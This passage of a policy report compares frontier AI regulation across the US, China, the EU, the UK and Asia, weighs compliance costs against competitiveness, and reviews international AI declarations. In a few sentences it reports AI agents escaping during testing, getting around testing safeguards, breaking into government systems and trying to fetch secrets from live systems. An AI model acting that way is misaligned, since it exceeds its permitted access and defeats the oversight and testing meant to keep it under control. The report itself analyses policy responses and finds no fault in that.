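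| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care for AI companies; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal safety agency exists |

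The FRONTIER Act, written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, has gone furthest towards a cross-party compromise. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. An emergency order under the bill could cover development and use inside the company as well as release. This matters because the agents behind the 2026 break-ins often escaped during testing.

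Republican support has depended on preempting state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July would still have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan published a new outline that would keep stricter state laws in force. She also wants disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

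From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so a frontier AI law will need either Trump's signature or votes from a good number of Republicans. Some Republicans are interested. A new cross-party House caucus of more than two dozen members wants to limit AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

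### China

In 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into use, in fields from manufacturing to public services. It sets targets for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Chinese officials describe their approach as balancing development and safety. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) identifies this balance as the principle behind several Chinese documents, including an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that addresses the risk of losing control of the technology. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties of its own. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 includes both aims in one article,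 which commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to strengthen monitoring of AI risks.

China has no general AI law, but it has issued binding national rules one problem at a time. Rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what a user sees online, took effect in 2022. Rules for generative AI services, which produce text or images, followed in 2023. They require a company whose service could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators added labeling rules for AI-generated content in 2025. In 2026 they issued rules for AI that imitates human companions, and then guidance on AI agents. This approach lets officials respond to a new product within months.

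On paper, Chinese developers face more national rules than American ones. But much of what the authorities check is content, including whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, which has little to do with AI safety. The 2023 rules also don't apply to systems that aren't offered to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a company runs only in its own laboratory.

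On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. A life cycle normally includes training and internal testing, so the standards could cover the stage that China's 2023 rules leave out. Their effect will depend on whether they bind companies and whether anyone checks compliance. The same agency coordinates AI Plus, which could help it build safety into the expansion from the start, or could lead it to put safety second when adoption targets are at risk.

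### The European Union

The EU has the most comprehensive AI law of the four. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few outright, such as social scoring, and sets strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A company that supplies a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure people can oversee it.

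Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act, whose duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

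The European Commission has long argued that trustworthy AI and competitive AI go together, and that one set of rules for 27 countries is easier for companies than 27 separate ones. Schruers asks for a similar single standard in the United States, although the EU's is far from minimally burdensome.

European companies still complained about the cost and the uncertainty, and the EU gave some ground. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify its technology laws. It argued that companies couldn't fairly be held to the high-risk rules before the technical standards for meeting them were ready, and it presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It moved the high-risk deadlines:

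| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the first set of duties by 16 months, six days before they were due to take effect. Job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection, and companies that had prepared on time gained nothing by it. The duties on frontier developers remain in place, however, so the postponement is weaker evidence that Europe is unwilling to regulate frontier AI than the headlines might suggest. The amendment also tightened the AI Act in one respect, by banning AI apps that create fake nude images of real people.

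### The United Kingdom

Britain decided to test frontier models before passing a law about them. Its government had promised in 2021 to make the country a "global AI superpower", and in 2022 it told existing regulators to oversee the uses of AI lightly and not to regulate the technology itself. ChatGPT's release later that year made this approach look insufficient. In 2023, Britain responded by founding its testing institute and hosting the first AI summit, but it declined to regulate how companies develop frontier AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate this but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

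As of early December 2026, the British government still had not introduced an AI bill or set a date for one. When MPs asked about a bill on 30 November, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree on them in November 2027, when Britain hosts the G20 group of large economies, but he accepted that some safeguards might be needed sooner.

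The UK is putting more money into AI safety than before. The latest budget provides £500 million on top of an earlier £200 million, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). The new money will be split between testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

The institute's weakness is that companies cooperate with it by choice. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's expertise but noted that the institute has no right to see a model before release, no guarantee of hearing about incidents and no power to act if it disagrees with a company's own safety assessment. The committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to stop a release.

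Britain's access to frontier models also depends on Washington. The United States had blocked the institute's access, but by October the institute was testing the models again, Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government credited the new tests to work with leading developers and American officials.

#### Why not legislate?

In a BBC interview in early December, Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was asked about forcing developers to accept independent tests. He said Britain might then lose access to frontier models, most of which come from the United States and, somewhat later, China. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports his argument that a country with rules and "no one to regulate" would be as badly off as one with every developer and no rules. He preferred to prepare for harm, work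 with partners and build up British AI companies.

Reynolds worries that a country without a leading developer can't make demands of one, which differs from the fear of being overtaken in racing models such as Armstrong and colleagues'. The American block on testing lends some weight to his point about dependence. But Britain had no testing law for the American government to object to when it imposed the block, so this is poor evidence that Britain would lose access by passing one. The EU is already taking the risk that Reynolds wants to avoid, though it has a much larger market to bargain with.

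The committee also argued from growth. Its MPs wrote that Britain will benefit from AI only if people and businesses use it widely, and that they won't if they don't trust it, especially after agents had broken out of tests and entered government systems. The MPs also saw a possible export industry in AI assurance, the business of checking other companies' systems. Both sides in Britain therefore claim to be protecting growth, but they disagree about whether lost trust or lost access is the greater danger. Neither side has offered much evidence of how large the danger it warns of is.

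#### Legislation through a cybersecurity bill

Britain is introducing some AI rules through broader legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Woollacott (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that his announcement contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers. A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament.

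Most of that bill concerns potential victims. Providers of essential services such as hospitals and water companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches AI developers. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it does far too little, because it only lets the government gather information after someone has lost control of an AI agent. Miller's company monitors its own agents and has caught one trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, but it would not have to report a near miss like that.

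Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* supports the narrower reading, since it gives the aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Ministers may not have settled the clause's reach, because the details will come in later regulations, after consultation with industry. Miller reports that when an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

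Britain therefore still chooses to test first, with a limited exception for cybersecurity. The government has also rejected a "kill switch", a legal power to have a model turned off in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A Labour MP's bill to ban superintelligence has no government support and is unlikely to pass.

### Japan, South Korea and India

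Japan and South Korea have both passed general AI laws designed to promote the industry. Japan's 2025 law contains no fines. Officials can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, and they rely on companies cooperating to protect their reputations. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and in 2024 it announced 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion at the time) of public support for AI and computer chips by 2030.

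South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would impose none for at least the first year. The government also set aside about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in its 2026 budget, as part of a plan to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. For a large developer, losing that support would matter far more than the fine.

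India has no AI law. In 2024 it approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The largest share pays for computing power that start-ups and researchers can rent cheaply. Indian officials argue that existing laws already cover most harms and that a developing country shouldn't hold back a technology it needs for health care, farming and education. In guidelines published in November 2025, they ranked the two aims more openly than most governments do, putting responsible innovation ahead of cautionary restraint, other things being equal.

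## Does managing AI harms cost a country its competitiveness?

When governments weaken or postpone AI rules, they usually cite competitiveness, meaning a country's ability to develop AI and profit from it compared with other countries. They worry that compliance will take money away from research, that companies and investors will go elsewhere, that only large firms can afford the paperwork, and that less careful rivals will get ahead. Supporters of regulation reply that people adopt technology they trust and that clear rules help companies avoid legal trouble. They also expect foreign firms to obey the rules of any large enough market, and they warn that one bad accident can set back a whole industry.

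AI rules differ widely in how many companies they cover, though both sides often talk about them as if they were all alike. Rules on frontier developers apply to very few firms. California's SB 53 covers only developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and its heaviest duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). While SB 53 was still a bill, only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, were publicly known to have models that large, according to the forum post *SB 53 FAQs*. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, can apply to any company that sells hiring software, and European data protection law applies to almost every business with customers. Most of the evidence of economic damage comes from these broader laws.

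### What compliance costs

The best-known estimate of what the EU's AI Act would cost is among the least reliable. It comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (2021), written when the Act was only a proposal, which also predicted that the Act would cut AI investment by almost 20%. The €31 billion seems to come from multiplying all expected AI spending in Europe by 17%, an overhead figure from a study that the think tank CEPS led for the European Commission. CEPS's researchers objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They had meant the 17% to apply only to high-risk systems, which they took to be a tenth of the total, and only to companies that weren't already doing anything the law would require. Applying it to a tenth of spending gives about €3 billion, and existing good practice would lower that further.

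Small firms could still face a large bill. CEPS estimated that a company would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system is the set of documented procedures a firm uses to check that its products meet their requirements. Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small firm is roughly the top of that range plus a year's maintenance. A rebuttal in Tech Monitor called this a "truly exceptional case", because most of the firms in question already have such a system under product safety law, but Mueller stood by his figure.

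For frontier developers, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives an estimate of about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations. That pays for five extra staff to test the model for about five months, an outside evaluation, and documentation. Intellera (2022) modelled a small firm with 150 staff that spends €3.4 million a year on AI research and development. Putting the figures together shows how differently a largely fixed cost weighs on the two:

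| | Small firm with a high-risk product | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | €193,000–330,000 to set up | €1.4 million per model |
| Spending on AI | €3.4 million a year | €1.99 billion per model |
| Cost as a share of spending | 5.7–9.7% | 0.07% |

The frontier developer pays at least four times as much as the small firm, but its cost as a share of spending is roughly 80 to 140 times lower. The comparison is rough because it uses the small firm's yearly research budget but the frontier developer's total investment in a model, and the two firms have different duties. The small firm's cost is only 0.8% to 1.4% of its €23.2 million revenue. The Future Society also favoured stricter rules and was costing a draft of the law. But even if the frontier developer's actual cost were ten times higher, it would be under 1% of the investment.

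Some critics think official estimates are too low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* tested this by asking three chatbots how much work a proposed US reporting rule would require. Claude predicted 1,140 hours in the first year and ChatGPT predicted 280, compared with an official estimate of 333. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and even 1,140 hours is only about seven months' work for one person.

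State fines are small for these companies too. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A $3 million fine would take 0.6% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million.

Broad rules therefore do favour incumbents, but frontier rules with high thresholds mostly do not, because they exempt small firms. Governments can also lighten broad rules for small firms without dropping them. Eunews (2025) reported that the European Commission expected simpler documentation for smaller companies to save at least €225 million a year.

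### Delayed products

Delay threatens a frontier developer more than paperwork does, and companies do hold AI products back from Europe. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States, according to Euronews (2026). Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Anthropic delayed the web version of Claude 3 Opus by 71 days, and Meta delayed or withheld more than a quarter of its models.

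The AI Act probably wasn't responsible for delays to frontier AI in the EU. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes them mainly to data protection rules and finds no strong evidence that the Act delayed anything. That finding is provisional, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

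To explain why Britain had fewer delays than the EU, GovAI points to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and to its regulators taking longer to clarify how data protection law applied to language models. The text of the law can't explain the difference, because Britain kept most of it after leaving the EU. The comparison is some of the best evidence that clear rules reduce legal risk. Companies would have faced similar uncertainty if the EU had applied the AI Act's high-risk rules before the technical standards were ready, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

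Other delays have nothing to do with AI safety. In June 2026 Apple withheld its new Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports Apple's complaint that regulators had rejected every proposal it made. By October, new assistants from Meta and OpenAI had also launched in the United States but largely not in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies insist they are being prudent. Companies have reasons to exaggerate the law's role, so their explanations alone can't show whether it caused the delays.

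Small firms also complain of delays. Nearly 60% of the small European tech companies in a trade group's survey said regulation had delayed a product, according to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. But 44% of small American companies said the same, though the US has nothing like the AI Act. At most, about 16 percentage points of the European figure reflect Europe's stricter rules. The survey also relied on the companies' own judgment of what had caused their delays.

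### Investment and new products after GDPR

The best studies of how strict digital regulation affects an economy examine the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) compared 97,717 venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from 2014 to 2019. After GDPR took effect, EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. Deals by EU investors did not fall significantly, and the decline in American-led investment eased over time.

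*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, uses a triple-difference design. It compares the change in investment in Europe with the change in the United States, and then compares that difference between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't. This keeps a general slump in European investment from being mistaken for an effect of the law. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no EU partner fell by 19.2%. Joint deals became more common, so some of the Americans had found partners rather than left.

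The economists put the drop in American investment at about $1.6 billion a year, which is small compared with Europe's overall shortage of capital. Since 2013, American venture funds have raised about $800 billion more than European ones, or more than $60 billion a year.

GDPR seems to have done more damage to new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. About a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The lost apps had a combined market share of only about 3.3%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, so users lost little immediately.

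The apps that nobody launched probably mattered more. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that quickly reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run, users will lose 32% of their consumer surplus, the value they get from apps beyond what they pay. The estimate leaves out the value of better privacy. It is also hard to know what would have happened without GDPR, because the law covers any app with European users, leaving few unaffected apps for comparison.

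These findings are a poor guide to frontier AI rules. GDPR applied to millions of products, and it reduced developers' income as well as raising their costs, because they needed consent to use people's data for targeted advertising. In a survey of 650 German app developers, 38% of those who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A requirement to test frontier models affects only a handful of companies and doesn't restrict how they make money. GDPR is a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk rules, which also apply to many small firms, although those rules don't restrict advertising either.

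### Do countries with fewer rules do better?

The United States has no general AI law and attracts by far the most private AI investment. Stanford University's AI Index put the 2024 total at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's support. Britain had no general AI law either but received only about 4% of the American total, so deep capital markets, large technology companies and a concentration of researchers are more likely explanations for most of the American lead.

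AI use varies as much within the EU as between continents. The App Association, the trade group that surveyed small firms about delays, found that only half of EU and UK start-ups actively used AI, while nearly two-thirds did in the United States. Yet Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found in 2024 that about 28% of Danish businesses with ten or more employees used AI, compared with 3% of Romanian ones. Both countries are subject to the same EU laws, so differences in skills, income and the mix of industries can matter far more than regulation.

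### Trust and accidents

The argument that trust raises adoption is plausible, but surveys give it limited support. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, and 70% thought it needed regulation. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it. They might use it more, or for more important tasks, if they trusted it, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether they would, or whether regulation would make them trust it.

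Accidents can set back an entire industry. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power. But sometimes only the company responsible suffers. California suspended the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its owner later gave up on robotaxis, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding. The AI break-ins of 2026 have so far led to apologies, inquiries and draft laws but no general halt, though a disaster on the scale of Fukushima might have a very different effect.

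### Do foreign companies follow the rules?

A country gives up less by regulating if foreign competitors have to follow the same rules to sell there. The EU is the best test because its market is large and its rules apply to foreign developers. By October 2026, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures and had also questioned Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, but Meta refused.

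A company can answer questions without complying, but companies now have more reason to take the rules seriously. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. So far, most leading American developers have accepted the EU's duties on frontier models, though some withhold products because of other European laws. This fits the cost estimates, since testing and documenting a model costs little compared with the revenue from a market of about 450 million people.

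### Can a country spend a lead on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the United States should build a lead and use some of it for safety works only if the lead is long enough. Estimates of the American lead over China differ widely. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders put China about two years behind because it has less computing power. But the models look much closer. *China* (AKE, 2026) reports that in July 2026 independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

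In April 2026 Anthropic used a lead over its competitors to improve safety. It withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because the model was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), an American developer reported in September that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks at a comparable level. The lead gave defenders about five months, which is valuable time for fixing software but probably too little to solve a hard research problem such as keeping a very capable AI under control.

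#### American companies and Chinese models

The committee's report, written with the House Select Committee on China, is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own computers. But OpenRouter probably attracts customers who shop around, so its share may not be typical of American business. Airbnb said its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models and used only a few Chinese ones, through American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

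Companies choose these models for their price and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times more for the same amount of text. Customers can also retrain an open-weight model on their own data, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor did when it built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Safety rules can hardly explain the switch, since the United States has few of them and compliance costs are tiny compared with the price gap.

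Trust has some effect on how companies use Chinese models. Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. DoorDash still uses them but treats their outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren finds the committees' security case vague and thinks the bigger danger is that American developers can't compete on price.

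This creates two difficulties for the argument that a leading country can give up some of its lead for safety. A leader's safeguards protect only the people who use its models, and the cheaper alternatives may have weaker ones. CNAS (2026) reports that in US government tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing power.

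A lead also shrinks if rivals train their models on the leader's outputs. The House Committee on Homeland Security attributes much of China's apparent progress to this practice, called distillation. If that is right, American developers' advances also help their Chinese rivals advance. The committee wants to justify tougher action against China, but Chinese developers' strong results with less computing power make some distillation plausible.

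China may also be pursuing a different goal from the United States. When Chinese officials speak of "general AI", they focus on goals such as higher manufacturing productivity rather than on rivalling the human mind, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). If the contest is over who uses AI most widely, a few months of extra testing at the frontier would weaken the United States' position less than high prices do.

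The two House committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and contracts and creating a national programme to build American open-weight models. A wider ban would be difficult because the models are free online and the courts might treat a ban as a restriction on speech. An American programme could win back customers, but it would also release more capable models whose safeguards anyone can remove. China faces the same problem with its own models. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is moving towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing the security of frontier ones and keeping the most sensitive at home.

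## What have governments agreed at summits and at the United Nations?

Governments have signed at least seven prominent international declarations on AI since November 2023. None is binding, but they show what rivals were willing to say together in public, and some led to practical work such as joint testing. Declarations with more signatories generally promised less on safety.

| Text | Date | Main demand | Notable signatories and absentees |
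|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Study and manage the risks of frontier AI together | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, China and Britain |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Pursue safety, innovation and inclusion; connect safety institutes | Ten countries and the EU, including the United States and Britain; not China |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India; not the United States or Britain |
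| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Spread access to AI and its benefits | 91 countries and international organisations, including the EU |
| Carolina Principles | 2 September 2026 | Rely on existing rules and add new ones only to fill gaps | G20 ministers, including those of the United States, China and Russia |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | Test models before release; explore an international institution | 20 countries and the European Commission, including Germany, Canada and Australia; not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India |
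| Paris call for AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | Evaluate models independently, share alerts, clarify responsibilities | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic; not the United States, China, Britain, Google or Meta |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and limited attendance to 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm if people misuse it or lose control of it. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies to deal with them, but they set no tests, deadlines or limits. The main achievement was that the United States and China, which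 were competing over AI, signed the same text about its dangers.

Six months later, South Korea and Britain hosted a follow-up summit in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that the summit's name no longer included "safety", and that innovation and inclusion became core aims. Only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. They agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. A larger group of ministers agreed to work on risk thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. AI companies also made safety commitments. Seoul was more practical than Bletchley, but China signed neither government text.

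France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. It was much bigger than the first two, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and France announced more than €109 billion of investment. The signatories of the final statement promised to widen access to AI, avoid market concentration, study AI's effects on jobs and make the technology more sustainable. Some of them also launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest.

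The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to reliable information. They added nothing about AI-assisted weapons or loss of control.

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories, but the official list, which the Canadian Prime Minister's office published, has 60 names: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

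Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said it didn't provide enough "practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. The American government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Olson, *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*). The statement contained no regulation, so he probably meant European law. He criticised the EU's privacy law and its Digital Services Act by name.

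Safety campaigners were unhappy too. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign such a vague text, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end so that governments could focus on existing work at the UN and elsewhere.

India still hosted another summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", most of which concern spreading the benefits of AI through skills, affordable internet connections, and access to basic AI tools. One pillar covers trustworthy AI, and its main product is a planned Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform for technical resources and good practice, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*. The declaration had about three times as many endorsements as Bletchley's.

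The growth in the number of countries taking part probably explains much of the move away from safety. Most of the countries that joined later have no frontier developer, and for many of them lack of access to AI is a more immediate problem than loss of control over it. A larger group also finds it harder to agree on anything specific. The hosts mattered too, because both France and India wanted investment in their own industries.

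AI adoption was always on the international agenda, however. G20 leaders endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation in September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. That first summit was unusual in concentrating on danger, and later hosts returned to what governments had been saying elsewhere.

### The Carolina Principles

The United States pushed further for AI adoption in 2026, when it held the presidency of the G20, a group of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. On 2 September, ministers meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, backed the Carolina Principles. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all G20 members had endorsed them, including China and Russia. The heads of OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX attended and supported the American approach.

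Reporters described the principles in stronger terms than the ministers used. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that, under the principles, governments should avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that the principles favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical risks. The US Department of Commerce's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* contains neither idea, nor the term "AI". The point about hypothetical risks resembles what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at the meeting.

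The text consists of 24 aims for any emerging technology, many of them about research funding and bringing products to market. Four matter most for AI safety:

- Governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate".
- They should focus new regulation on problems that existing law can't adequately address.
- They should consider the cost of delaying a technology, "among other factors".
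- They should promote international standards and voluntary international cooperation.

Before the meeting, Reuters reported, in a story carried by GDN Online, that the United States would press members to avoid creating new AI rules. It based this on prepared remarks by the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios. But the final wording leaves room for such rules, which helps explain how the EU, which has an AI Act, and China, which has binding rules on generative AI, could agree to it.

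Disputes continued despite agreement on the text. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said after the meeting that governments needed to work together on the new threats, particularly the recent attacks by rogue AI models. In the same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology and criticised Anthropic for keeping its most powerful models from China.

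### The Call for Control

Nineteen days after the Chapel Hill meeting, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in New York. They and their co-signatories cited the AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computers. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out three requests:

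1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

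Leaders of 20 countries signed at the launch, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The official list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Several press reports said that 22 countries had signed, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 plus the Commission. Other leaders can still sign.

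The leaders first asked companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, but they didn't say who would make it mandatory or commit to passing a law. The Hindustan Times pointed out that the Call creates no agency or compulsory testing regime and leaves the thresholds undefined.

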